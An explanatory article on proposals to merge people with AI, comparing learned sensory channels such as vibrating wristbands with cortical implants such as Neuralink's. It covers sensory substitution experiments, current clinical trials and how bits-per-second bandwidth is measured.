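# Learned sensory channels or brain implants as a way to join people with AI

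## The proposal to merge with AI and the two routes into the brain

Merging with AI means joining a person and an AI system through a lasting, fast, two-way link, close enough that the two act as one agent. Nobody has built such a link. People in Silicon Valley have for years called this idea "the Merge". *The Merge*, Vance's LIFE magazine profile of the first person to receive an implant from the company Neuralink, describes it as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. The best-known advocates of merging are Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both expect AI to surpass human ability and would rather join it than compete with it.

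A link between a person and an AI could reach the brain in two ways. A peripheral channel uses existing senses and muscles. Skin, ears and eyes carry signals in, and hands and voice carry them out. A direct cortical interface bypasses these and connects to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, usually through implanted electrodes. The peripheral channel needs a removable device, whereas the cortical interface needs neurosurgery, so it matters a great deal whether surgery offers any advantage.

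### What proponents want

Musk's case for merging with AI is about how fast people can communicate with it. The fullest statement of his case is Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future (G-Rated Version)*, a very long post that the blogger Tim Urban published in 2017. Musk starts from the idea that people are already part machine, because a phone remembers things, does sums and answers questions for its owner, and so works as an extra layer of the mind. But the connection is slow, because people take in a lot through their eyes but can send out only what they can say or type, usually with two thumbs on a phone. An AI could do an enormous amount of work in the time a person needs to finish one sentence. Musk concludes that people who keep to speech and typing will fall further behind as AI improves, and may end up like house cats, comfortable but without a say. With a much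 faster link, he argues, AI could become an extension of each person's own will.

In Urban's history of communication, language let one person's discovery reach the whole tribe, writing let it outlast the discoverer, and printing and the internet carried it to almost everyone. Urban argues that with each step humanity came to work more like a single organism, which he calls the Human Colossus, and inventions came faster. This is partly because two people can form only one conversation group, while twenty can form 1,048,555. The history is a good argument that better communication is valuable, but a weaker one for electrodes, because every step worked through ears and eyes. Speech is itself a learned channel, one whose signals mean nothing to the user at first and gain meaning through practice. A baby, for example, has to learn what the sound "rock" stands for by hearing people use it.

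Altman's case for merging has less to do with speed than with avoiding conflict. In *The Merge*, a short 2017 essay, he argues that superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first. He expects two species to come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can. He therefore thinks it would be better for everyone to be on one team, and calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". His definition of a merge is broad enough to include both plugging electrodes into the brain and everybody becoming close friends with a chatbot.

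If friendship with a chatbot can prevent the conflict, then shared aims are what prevent it, and the speed of the link matters little. A fast connection between two parties with different aims does not give them the same aims. Altman's example of a merge already under way, phones and social media feeds, is not reassuring either, since he admits that he finds it very hard to resist what their algorithms push him to do.

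*Humanity's Next Leap*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, later described a faster fusion of people and machines as one of the breakthroughs humanity needs to keep its collective grasp on the world. A critic in The Nation (2026) compared Altman's essay with his statement of 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people", and found that reassurance hard to believe from someone who had written about merging as the way to survive.

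### Neurons, cortex and a dentist's chair

The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with electrical pulses called spikes, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. Spikes are much alike, but which neurons fire, and when, varies. The neural code is the relation between these patterns and what they stand for, and neuroscientists have worked out only parts of it. Much of the processing involved in seeing, feeling, planning and speaking happens in the cortex, a folded sheet a few millimetres thick. Its areas specialise. The visual cortex, at the back of the head, handles signals from the eyes, and the motor cortex, nearer the top, sends commands for movement.

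A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain to a computer by recording from the brain, stimulating it, or both. Unlike a keyboard, it bypasses the peripheral nerves and muscles, as Zhang (2026) explains in the review *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*. An electrode beside a few neurons can pick up their spikes, and software then turns the pattern into a command. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 such electrodes, spread over 64 threads too fine for a human hand to insert. To stimulate the brain, an electrode passes a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. In the visual cortex, this produces a phosphene, a spot of light that the person sees although no light has entered the eye.

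The brain also has plasticity, the capacity to alter its connections and responses with experience. Sensory substitution, in which a device delivers information normally carried by one sense through another, depends on this capacity. The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita gave the classic demonstration in 1969. He and his colleagues mounted 400 vibrating points, in twenty rows of twenty, on the back of an old dentist's chair and wired them to a television camera. Blind volunteers leaned against the points, aimed the camera themselves and felt its picture as a pattern on the skin. After some hours of practice they could recognise familiar objects, such as a telephone or a cup, and some began to perceive the objects in front of them rather than as a tickle on the back. The team did not need to know how neurons represent these objects. However, the picture was very coarse, and the volunteers needed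 training to get anything from it.

### Two positions that answer different questions

Input here means information going from the machine to the person, and output means the reverse. The two best-known positions are mostly about different directions.

David Eagleman, a neuroscientist at Stanford, favours using cheap wearables to send information to the brain. He thinks the brain can learn to use almost any signal that varies in step with something in the world, and he co-founded a company, Neosensory, that makes a vibrating wristband. If he is right, people could learn to receive a new stream of data from an AI by practising with a device worn on the skin, without surgery or a theory of the neural code. The device would not help them type or talk faster.

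Musk backs electrodes in the cortex, and his main complaint is that fingers and tongues are too slow for output. He wants to detect a person's intentions before the muscles move, and to record from more neurons as the technology improves. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which announced that the company was funding a Neuralink rival, also leans toward output, describing "a more direct way to express intent". Musk wants input too, and Neuralink is developing a vision implant, but a person could accept everything Eagleman claims and still agree with Musk that output is too slow.

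The wristband and the implant compete only on input, where the disagreement is over whether electrodes can deliver anything useful that a trained sense cannot. For output, the implant has to work better than hands and voices.

### One message by both routes

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, is booking a trip and reaches a payment it isn't allowed to make alone. It has one message to send its owner: "The agent needs your approval."

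The first example is a wristband with four small motors. Engineers have to build the band, a radio link to the owner's phone and a rule that turns the agent's request into a pattern, such as two long buzzes that run across the wrist. The motors stimulate touch receptors in the skin, which send signals up the arm and spinal cord to the cortex along nerves the wearer has had since birth. The engineers don't need to know what those signals look like, but the wearer has to learn through repetition that the pattern means an agent is waiting. One message like this should not take long to learn. A fuller one, with the agent's name, the sum of money and the payee, would need many more patterns and far more practice, or else a glance at the phone.

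To send the same message through a grid of electrodes in the visual cortex, a surgeon has to open the skull and place the grid, and engineers have to build stimulators that stay safe and keep working inside living tissue for years. The team then has to map the phosphenes, because their layout differs from one brain to the next. They stimulate the electrodes one by one while the user reports where each phosphene appears. The team can choose how to send the message only after this mapping is done.

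The phosphenes could serve as dots that draw the word "approve". This is matched encoding, which means designing a signal to evoke activity that the brain already knows how to interpret. A user who could read print before would have little to learn, but present devices are too crude for this. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) describes an implant from the Illinois Institute of Technology that surgeons have now placed in a third blind patient. Its developers compare the result to looking at the world through the holes of a colander, and nobody can read with it.

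The team could also settle for two flashes on the left and tell the user what they mean. That is again a learned channel, so the user has the same kind of task as the wearer of the wristband, but needs an operation first. The boldest option would be to skip the flashes and evoke the thought itself, so that the person simply knows that the agent is waiting. Nobody knows how to do this, because nobody knows which pattern of activity in a given person's brain stands for an agent that needs permission.

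The owner still has to answer, which requires output from the brain. The wearer of the wristband taps a button or says yes. Someone with electrodes in the motor cortex can answer without moving, because software turns their intended movements into cursor motion. Noland Arbaugh, the man in Vance's profile, had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years when he received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. Until then he had operated a screen with a stick in his mouth, so the implant is a large gain for him. For someone who can use their hands, a simple yes takes a moment by either route, and most of the time goes into deciding whether to give it.

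### Who is pursuing it in late 2026

Neuralink is furthest along with implants in people, and so far it has tested them only on people with severe disabilities. Its recruiting page, *Restore independence through clinical trials*, listed two active trials in late November 2026. In the first, people with quadriplegia use the implant to operate a computer and a robotic arm. Their quadriplegia results from a spinal cord injury, a brain stem stroke or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In the second, called VOICE, people with severe speech impairment try to produce a spoken voice from their neural activity. VOICE began in October 2025 and should finish in October 2028, according to the registry data in FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*.

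The device-control work also runs outside the United States. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports on the British arm, GB-PRIME, whose seven patients had surgery between October and December 2025. Surgeons in Toronto passed the threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without cutting it away for the first time in May 2026. Neuralink hopes this will make the operation faster and safer, according to Road to VR's *Elon Musk’s Brain-chip Startup Aims for Scalability with New Transdural Procedure*.

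On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it to begin the newest study, LINK, which the company calls the first American pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study whose results a company can use to seek permission to sell a device. The clearance covers only the trial, and the implant remains experimental. Neuralink counts more than 30 participants to date (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Enrolment is open to people with ALS, who will try to move a cursor, type and operate assistive devices (Faisal, 2026, *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial*).

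All of these trials test output. Neuralink's project for input is Blindsight. Musk says it already works in monkeys, but the company has not reported implanting it in a person. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) explains that a camera would capture the scene and the implant would turn it into pulses to the visual cortex, producing phosphenes. In September 2024 the FDA gave the device a Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval. In June 2025 Musk said that one monkey had carried a visual implant for about three years, and promised the first human implants within six to twelve months. AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*, which checked the claims in circulation, found no public report of a human implant by 11 October 2026. On 3 December Musk again said that the first would come soon, though the recruiting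 page had shown no vision trial a week earlier. Radar Digital's *Neuralink presents Blindsight implant to restore vision* notes that the company keeps a registry of people interested in future vision trials.

Merging would also require healthy people to want the operation. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reported that Neuralink hopes to implant its device in a healthy person by 2030, as a step toward a consumer product.

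Merge Labs, named after the idea of merging with AI, is betting that few people will ever want brain electrodes. Its co-founders are the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania, Sandro Herbig and Altman, who is involved in a personal capacity. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was joining the lab's first funding round. The round raised $252 million, and the other investors included Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, head of the games company Valve, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*.

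Merge Labs says on its hiring page that it is developing interfaces that connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". In its launch post, quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman*, the company adds ultrasound to the plan and promises to "avoid implants into brain tissue". The founders argued to Core Memory that electrodes record only from the neurons next to them and can scar the tissue they enter, while ultrasound reaches many centimetres deep and can cover almost the whole brain.

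Existing ultrasound systems lag behind neural activity because they track blood, which flows to neurons after they have fired. Zhang puts the delay at one to two seconds, far longer than a spike. Merge Labs wants to add proteins to neurons so that ultrasound can detect the neurons' activity more accurately. It has not said how it would deliver the proteins. Core Memory presumes it would use a gene therapy, and points out that no existing one could spread widely enough through the brain. The first device might sit on top of the dura, which would still require going through the skull, and an external version might follow later. Blania expects the work to take many years.

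## Learning a signal and decoding the neural code are different from where the signal enters

A signal can enter the nervous system through a wearable or an implant. With either one, the brain can learn what the signal means (a learned channel), or engineers who have deciphered the neural code can translate the signal into it (matched encoding). People who argue about merging with AI tend to pair wearables with learned channels and implants with matched encoding.

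Confusing how a signal is translated with where it enters distorts the arguments on both sides. Eagleman's point that nobody has to decipher the neural code first supports learning, but it favours the skin over implants only if the brain cannot learn from electrodes in the same way. Anyone who says that implants must wait for a theory of the neural code assumes that engineers, rather than the brain, must translate the signal.

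### Four combinations

Researchers have built devices of all four kinds. The clearest example of a learned channel on the skin is a system that turns English phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another, into patterns of touch. In *A comparative study of phoneme and word based learning of English words*, participants spent 100 minutes learning 100 words built from 39 phonemes. The best learners recognised more than 90% of the words, but results varied greatly between people.

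The most familiar peripheral device with a matched encoding is a screen of text. A phone can display "The agent needs your approval" and its owner understands at once, because the owner learned to read years ago. A less familiar example is a vibrating display that reproduces the timing of spoken words on the skin.

Visual implants in the cortex that draw with phosphenes aim for a matched encoding. *Optogenetic activation of visual thalamus generates artificial visual percepts* recounts how blind volunteers recognised letters when electrodes traced the shapes in sequence. The best example of a learned channel in the cortex is an experiment in which monkeys used signals from eight electrodes to find hidden targets.

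| | The user's brain learns the code | The engineer matches the code to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| **Through the senses** | Touch patterns that stand for phonemes | Text on a screen; vibrations that follow the timing of speech |
| **Directly into the cortex** | Eight electrodes with arbitrarily assigned directions, tested in monkeys | Visual implants that draw shapes with phosphenes |

### The same distinction in symbols

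Suppose a device has to deliver a message *m*. It turns the message into a stimulus *s* = *f*(*m*), where *f* is the code that the engineer has chosen. The stimulus evokes brain activity *r* = *h*(*s*), where *h* depends on the device and on everything between it and the cortex. The brain then reads the activity as *g*(*r*). Communication works if, most of the time,

*g*(*h*(*f*(*m*))) = *m*.

Where the signal enters affects *h*. For a wristband, *h* includes the receptors in the skin and the nerves of the arm, and for an electrode it includes the way current spreads through tissue. Who translates depends on whether *f* or *g* changes. Matched encoding adjusts *f* to suit the existing *g*, while a learned channel keeps *f* fixed and relies on *g* changing.

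When the wristband's wearer learns that two long buzzes mean an agent is waiting, the code and the motors stay the same, and only *g* changes.

If two messages evoke the same neural activity, because the motors sit too close together or the currents overlap, the learner cannot tell them apart, however much they practice. The learner also needs some other evidence of what the message was, such as a caption on the phone or the consequences of a wrong guess.

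The formula also helps explain why people bundle the two questions. Matching is easy at the senses. A typographer can check whether a word is legible by looking at it, without knowing anything about the visual cortex, because the eye and its nerves produce the right activity. An engineer who bypasses the eye has to produce that activity directly.

Dadarlat (2014) explains in *Artificial Sensory Feedback for Neural Prostheses* why reproducing the neural code with electrical stimulation is very hard. A pulse of current often activates neurons that the engineer did not intend to activate. Knowledge of the code is incomplete even for touch and the sense of where one's limbs are. The map of the body in the cortex can also change. After a hand loses all feeling, the part of the cortex that responded to it may come to respond to the face, and electrical stimulation itself alters the map.

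Cortical stimulation can partly match a natural sensation. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* reports that rats trained to respond to whisker movement at first responded to cortical stimulation too, but soon learned to distinguish the two. The stimulation was evidently similar enough to whisker movement to trigger the trained response. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a 2023 review, separates such "direct transfer" from learning-based artificial sensation, and reports that most behavioural studies have required some training.

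### Monkeys learn an arbitrary code

The experiment with eight electrodes put a code with no natural meaning into the cortex. In *A learning-based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration*, Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes (2015) trained two rhesus monkeys to reach for a target they could not see. The monkeys could feel where their arm was but needed a signal to locate the target relative to the hand.

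They could get this from a screen or from the electrodes. The screen showed about 600 moving dots. Some drifted together in the direction of the target, faster when it was further away, and the rest moved at random. The researchers controlled how clear the visual signal was by changing the share of dots that moved together.

The electrodes sat in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and the sense of limb position. The researchers arbitrarily assigned each one a direction, with the eight directions evenly spaced around a circle. Each electrode then delivered pulses at a rate of

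(*F*/2) × (1 + cos(*p* − *θ*)),

where *p* is the electrode's assigned direction, *θ* is the direction from the hand to the target, and *F* rises with the distance, up to 300 pulses per second. If *F* is 200, an electrode whose direction points straight at the target fires 200 times a second. Its two neighbours fire about 171 times, the electrodes at right angles 100 times, and the one pointing the opposite way not at all. The rates changed continuously as the hand moved.

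A monkey could not have learned what this pattern meant from anything earlier in its life. In one of the two animals, the neurons around the electrodes normally responded to touch on the shoulder, back, ear and parts of the head.

The monkeys first learned the task with the dots alone. They then practised with dots and stimulation together, while the researchers gradually cut the share of dots that moved together from 100% to 20 or 25%, which made the stimulation more useful. After roughly 20,000 practice trials for one monkey and 40,000 for the other, stimulation clearly improved their reaches, but they still did not reach without the dots. To get them started, the researchers showed a target circle and gradually faded it out, and temporarily made the hidden target three times as wide.

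After that, both monkeys could reach using stimulation alone. Dadarlat found that the target's direction explained 95% of the variation in the direction of one monkey's first movement, as good as with half the dots moving together. For the other monkey it explained 90%, compared with 96% with a perfectly clear visual signal. The monkeys found distance harder, and the better monkey's figure was 43 to 47% with stimulation and 72 to 75% with clear dots. In speed and straightness, their reaches with stimulation were about as good as with a screen on which 15 to 25% of the dots moved together.

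The monkeys also combined the two signals in the way that people combine sight and touch. If each signal gives an estimate with some random error, the best combination gives more weight to the more reliable one. Its variance, a measure of the error, is

*σ*²(both) = *σ*²(vision) × *σ*²(stimulation) / (*σ*²(vision) + *σ*²(stimulation)).

Combining two equally reliable signals should therefore halve the variance. The monkeys' reaches followed this prediction closely when the dots were about as clear as in training, and less closely when the dots were much clearer or much less clear. The monkeys also used the stimulation to correct their reaches partway through, so they were not just memorising a location at the start.

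This is strong evidence that a brain can learn a code designed by an engineer and sent into the cortex, though the message was simple and the training was long. The design also cannot show how the monkeys learned. The match in time between dots and stimulation may have been enough, or the rewards for successful reaches may have contributed.

A newer experiment suggests that learning need not take so long. In *Integration of learned artificial sensation with vision during freely-moving navigation*, Senneka and Dadarlat (2026) implanted 16 fine wires in the somatosensory cortex of each mouse and had the mice walk to targets on the floor of a chamber. The mice received both visual and electrical signals from the beginning, and reached 75% on combined trials after about 1,000 training trials. They did at least as well with stimulation alone as with vision alone, and best with both. Mice have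 poor eyesight, so beating their vision is easier than beating a monkey's, and walking to a spot is a different task from making a precise reach.

Learned signals can also work outside the sensory areas. In an experiment discussed in *Injecting Instructions into Premotor Cortex* (Lebedev and Ossadtchi, 2018), Mazurek and Schieber stimulated different sites in monkeys' premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, to signal which of four handles to grasp. The monkeys succeeded on 96 to 99% of trials.

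### Patterns of light through the skull

Electrodes are only one way to send a learned code into the cortex. *Patterned wireless transcranial optogenetics generates artificial perception* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first published online December 2025) describes an implant that uses light instead. It relies on optogenetics, the genetic modification of neurons so that light can activate them. The implant is about the size of a postage stamp and rests on a mouse's skull, beneath the scalp. Up to 64 micro-LEDs shine red light through the bone, so only light has to enter the brain tissue.

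The researchers linked one sequence of light across four regions of the cortex to a reward. To collect the reward, a mouse had to distinguish that sequence from many others and go to a particular port. The mice learned to do this without any corresponding sight, sound or touch. How well they distinguished two patterns depended on how far apart the patterns lay on the cortex and on the order of the flashes.

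Wu told SciTechDaily that the number of patterns the array can generate is "nearly infinite". But the mice only had to tell the rewarded pattern from the others, which is much easier than learning a separate meaning for each. The team plans to find out how many patterns a brain can learn to interpret. Using the method in people would require making their neurons sensitive to light.

The effect of distance and order shows that the choice of *f* matters even when the brain does the translating. *Brain-machine interface learning is facilitated by specific patterning of distributed cortical feedback* (Abbasi, Lassagne and colleagues, 2023) reports a stricter limit. Mice controlled a virtual cursor by changing the activity of neurons in the motor cortex, and received feedback as patterns of light on the somatosensory cortex. They learned only when the illuminated area moved across the cortex without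 jumps in space or time.

This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that the brain can learn any consistent signal. The monkeys did learn from electrodes whose directions the researchers had assigned arbitrarily, but their longer training of tens of thousands of trials, the visual signal they learned from, or the difference in species could explain their success. Until someone varies these factors separately, it makes sense for engineers to give similar messages similar patterns and to let the patterns change smoothly. This requires a rough map of the cortex, but not a full account of what its activity means.

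### Matching the code on the skin

For wearables, the opposite question is whether there is any point in matching a code to something familiar if the brain can learn an arbitrary one through the skin. Damera, Malone and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Metamodal Coupling of Vibrotactile and Auditory Speech Processing Systems* by teaching 20 adults to recognise spoken words from vibrations alone, using a different code for each of two groups.

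One group learned a vocoded code, in which the vibrations closely followed how the sound of a spoken word changes over time. The other learned a token-based code, which represented phonemes with abstract patterns. Both codes gave similar-sounding words similar patterns, so they differed mainly in whether the vibrations had the timing of speech.

The two groups learned the words equally well, but their brain scans differed. The scans used fMRI, which tracks changes in blood flow caused by brain activity. The trained vibrations activated speech areas in the superior temporal gyrus, which normally processes the sounds of words, only in the vocoded group. Activity in those areas also became more closely linked to activity in the areas for touch. The token-based group seemed to have memorised which pattern went with which word, according to Damera and colleagues' 2021 preprint.

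Both codes entered through the skin, but only the vocoded one recruited the brain's existing machinery for speech, so the place of entry did not determine how the brain handled the signal. Participants who used the vocoded code were no better at the task, so the experiment does not establish that it is the better code, even though the speech machinery already handles a huge vocabulary at conversational speed.

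*Efficient evaluation of coding strategies for transcutaneous language communication* found an advantage for an abstract code. Sixteen people learned words through vibrating motors on the arm. Some felt patterns derived from the strongest frequencies in the sound, while others felt a pattern for each phoneme. The phoneme group did better at every stage, remembered more words and showed signs of recognising new ones. An engineer can choose phoneme patterns that feel clearly different, whereas a code that follows the sound can carry details that the skin perceives poorly.

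Vibrations that follow speech help more clearly when people can also hear the speaker. *Can you feel what I am saying?*, a 2026 study, found that these vibrations helped listeners understand one person while several were talking. The auditory cortex also tracked the rise and fall of that person's voice more accurately. Here the skin adds to a signal the brain is already interpreting, so it makes sense for the vibrations to match the timing of the speech. The best code for a wearable therefore depends on whether it replaces another sense or supports it.

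### The cochlear implant is partly matched and partly learned

Cochlear implants are the most successful devices for sending information into the nervous system, and supporters of both approaches can cite them. A surgeon threads a strip of electrodes into the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, where they bypass the damaged part of the ear and stimulate the auditory nerve. The implants do not fit neatly into the table because they are more invasive than a wearable, but their signal still reaches the cortex along the natural route.

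Engineers do much of the translating in a cochlear implant. In a healthy ear, high-pitched sounds stimulate one end of the cochlea and low-pitched sounds the other. The implant's processor divides sound into frequency bands and sends the strength of each band to an electrode near the part of the cochlea that normally responds to those frequencies. This matched encoding uses one well-understood feature of the neural code, so engineers do not need to know how the brain represents words.

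The match is crude, however. A typical implant has 12 to 22 electrodes, and their currents overlap. An electrode may also sit at a place that normally responds to a different pitch from the one it delivers. Many users find voices strange or robotic at first, but understand more over several months as they get used to the signal.

Vocoded speech can give hearing people an impression of listening through a cochlear implant. It keeps the changing strength of a few frequency bands and discards much of the finer detail. *Resting-state functional connectivity changes following audio-tactile speech training* used vocoded sentences designed to resemble stimulation through an implant. In *Improved speech intelligibility in the presence of congruent vibrotactile speech input*, participants had two training sessions before the speech tests, partly because those with normal hearing needed to get used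 to vocoded speech, even though they already knew the language.

Lip-reading can help implant users learn to distinguish speech sounds. For example, "p" and "t" are hard to tell apart through an implant but look clearly different on a speaker's face. *Multisensory training can promote or impede visual perceptual learning of speech stimuli* argues that such visible differences can guide people toward the corresponding differences in sound. The dots similarly guided Dadarlat's monkeys toward differences in the electrical stimulation.

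Previous experience also matters a great deal. Adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak can draw on an existing *g* for spoken language, and often understand speech well with an implant. Adults who have been deaf from birth usually understand much less, even though their implants send the same kind of signal. Children born deaf can do far better if they receive implants early. The adult brain can therefore learn a new code, but only to a limited extent, and a partial match may work well only for someone whose brain already has something to match.

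### Output has the same two sides

For output, software called a decoder turns brain activity into commands. An engineer can fit the decoder to activity the person already produces. The usual method is to ask the person to imagine moving a cursor toward known targets, record their brain activity, and have a computer find the statistical relationship between the activity and the targets. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the decoder fixed while the person watches the cursor and learns which activity moves it in which direction.

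Typing and speech recognition also differ in whether the person or the machine has to adapt. A typist has to learn a keyboard's fixed layout, while most of the learning in speech recognition happens in the software.

The decoder and the user often adapt to each other. The decoder updates as it collects more recordings, while the user learns what works. This can speed up progress, but each is adjusting to something that is also changing. If the decoder changes too much at once, the user may have to give up habits that worked the day before.

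Matching neural activity to its meaning is easier for output than for input. When a person aims for a known target, the computer has a record of both the target and the neural activity, and can fit one to the other without a theory of the neural code. For input, the computer has a record of the stimulus it sent but cannot directly observe what the person perceived. It has to rely on the person's report or infer the perception from behaviour, which takes time for every pattern. Better decoders could therefore make output much faster while leaving input almost as hard as before.

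The two directions also depend on each other. Dadarlat notes that people who control a cursor or a robotic arm through an implant usually have only vision to guide them. Monkeys controlled a cursor better through a brain implant when they could also feel corresponding movements of their own arm. An artificial sense of position could give a paralysed person some of that benefit, and the experiments with arbitrary codes suggest it would not have to feel natural.

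### What this changes in the choice between skin and cortex

Engineers can design an implant before neuroscientists decode the neural code, if the user is willing to practise. They can choose a code that keeps messages distinct and changes smoothly, and the user's brain can learn what the signals mean. This answers a common objection to cortical input, but implants lose an advantage they might have had, since the user has to practise just as the wearer of a wristband does. To justify surgery, an implant with a learned code would have to deliver more patterns that the user can tell apart than a wristband does, or deliver them faster.

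A wearable still benefits from good engineering because, even with the brain's plasticity, people can learn one set of vibrations considerably better than another. For most messages from an AI, a new code would have to work better than ordinary language on a screen or in an earpiece, since the user has already spent years learning that language.

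## What counts as useful bandwidth

Researchers need a common unit to tell whether an implant delivers more information to a person than a wristband does, or gets more out of a person than a keyboard does. They usually use bits per second. People on every side of the debate call this measure bandwidth, but they use the word for several different quantities, and some of the boldest forecasts about merging people with AI depend on confusing them.

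### Counting in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers pick out one of four possibilities and three pick out one of eight, so a choice among *N* equally likely messages conveys log₂ *N* bits. In a game of Twenty Questions, the twenty answers can pick out one item from about a million.

Predictable messages convey less. A message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, and the average over all possible messages is the entropy,

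*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Suppose the owner of the trip-booking agent approves nine requests out of ten. The agent already expects a yes, so each yes carries only 0.15 bits of information. Each no carries 3.3 bits, and the average answer carries about 0.47 bits.

An information rate is the number of bits that get through per second, and errors lower it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, define the information in a second of human behaviour as

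*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*),

where *A* is what the person does and *C* is the context, including the task. When a typist copies a manuscript, *H*(*A*) is an observer's uncertainty about the next keystrokes, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer can read the manuscript too. If the typist never makes a mistake, nothing remains, and all of *H*(*A*) counts as information. Random slips are noise, which the formula subtracts.

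The task determines which differences count toward the rate. Whether a keystroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds doesn't change the text, so Zheng and Meister leave it out. Without a task, the rate could be as high as anyone liked, because measuring the typist's fingers more finely would always yield more bits.

### The score for cursor implants

Researchers usually test implants that move a cursor with a grid of squares. The computer picks a square at random, and the user has to steer the cursor there and select it. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, scored three participants with the formula

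bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / time.

*N* is the number of squares. The formula subtracts one from *N* because a real keyboard needs a delete key, which adds nothing to the message. Each incorrect selection cancels a correct one, since a keyboard user would have to use a selection to delete the mistake. If incorrect selections outnumber correct ones, the score is zero. The time is the length of the test in seconds.

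On a 6 × 6 grid, for example, each net selection counts as log₂ 35, or about 5.13 bits. A user who makes 30 correct selections and 3 wrong ones in a minute has 27 net selections and scores 27 × 5.13 / 60, or about 2.3 bits per second.

Because the squares are chosen at random, the score doesn't depend on predictive text or on how easy a sentence is. This makes it useful for comparing implants, but comparing it with a typing speed is misleading. One of Pandarinath's participants scored 3.7 bits per second on the grid and typed about 39 correct characters per minute. A letter of English carries only about one bit, so he typed at about 0.65 bits per second, although he made selections at nearly the same pace in both tasks. Someone who scores 10 bits per second on a grid is therefore communicating more slowly than a typist who produces 10 bits of English per second.

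Grid size also affects the score. In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, one participant's average rose from 1.67 to 2.90 bits per second after the researchers switched from a 6 × 6 to a 14 × 14 grid and adjusted the cursor's speed. The formula implies that net selections per second rose by only about 17%, while each selection counted for nearly 50% more bits. The higher score is legitimate because smaller squares demand more precision, but comparing records requires knowing which grid each one used.

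### Three quantities under one name

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) distinguishes three levels of what people call bandwidth. Interface capacity is how much signal a device can record or deliver per second, whether or not anyone can use it. Neural information is what a decoder can extract about the brain's state from those recordings or, for input, the distinct states that stimulation can induce. The usable information rate is how many bits per second a person can take in and act on, or deliberately express.

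A device's capacity and its usable rate can differ enormously. Neuralink's N1 collects about 200 million bits per second from its electrodes and can send about 1 million of them over Bluetooth, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, a fan-site page based on the company's announcements. Noland Arbaugh, the first user, had a record of 9.51 bits per second in July 2024. He set it with only about 15% of his electrodes active, after Neuralink had changed its decoding software, so his usable rate had risen even though his implant's capacity had shrunk.

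Most of the data the electrodes collect is of little use for working out where the user wants the cursor to go, but engineers cannot simply record less. Matt Angle of Paradromics, which builds high-data-rate brain implants, compares the problem to a roadside speed camera. A number plate takes only about eight bits per character to transmit, yet a camera with eight pixels could not read it (Angle, *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*).

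The same gap exists for input. "Nearly infinite" refers to the number of patterns Wu and colleagues' light-emitting implant can produce, not the number a mouse can tell apart.

ElonX reports that Musk has spoken of an advanced interface needing megabits, perhaps even gigabits, per second. The N1 can already transmit a megabit per second, but that is far more than people are likely to express. At one bit per character and five characters per word, it equals 200,000 words, or about two novels, every second, which is 100,000 times the rate of a fast typist.

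Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, has suggested the corpus callosum as a benchmark for joining minds with machines. This bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain has some 200 to 300 million connections, and people with an intact one normally feel like a single person. That number may be a reasonable guess at how many connections a very close union would need. But it is not evidence that people could express themselves at megabits per second, because people who have all those fibres still type at about 10 bits per second.

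### Typing, speech and reading by one method

The figure for typing comes from Zheng and Meister. An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or two per second. Five characters per word and one bit per character give

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

A letter carries so little information because English is predictable, and readers can often guess the next letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry 4.7 bits. In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English at roughly one bit per character. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters.

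The same method works for any use of words. Guidelines for instructional presentations recommend speaking at about 160 words per minute. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of language in people and machines.

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second, at one bit per character |
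|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Clear narration | 160 | 13 |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | 20 |

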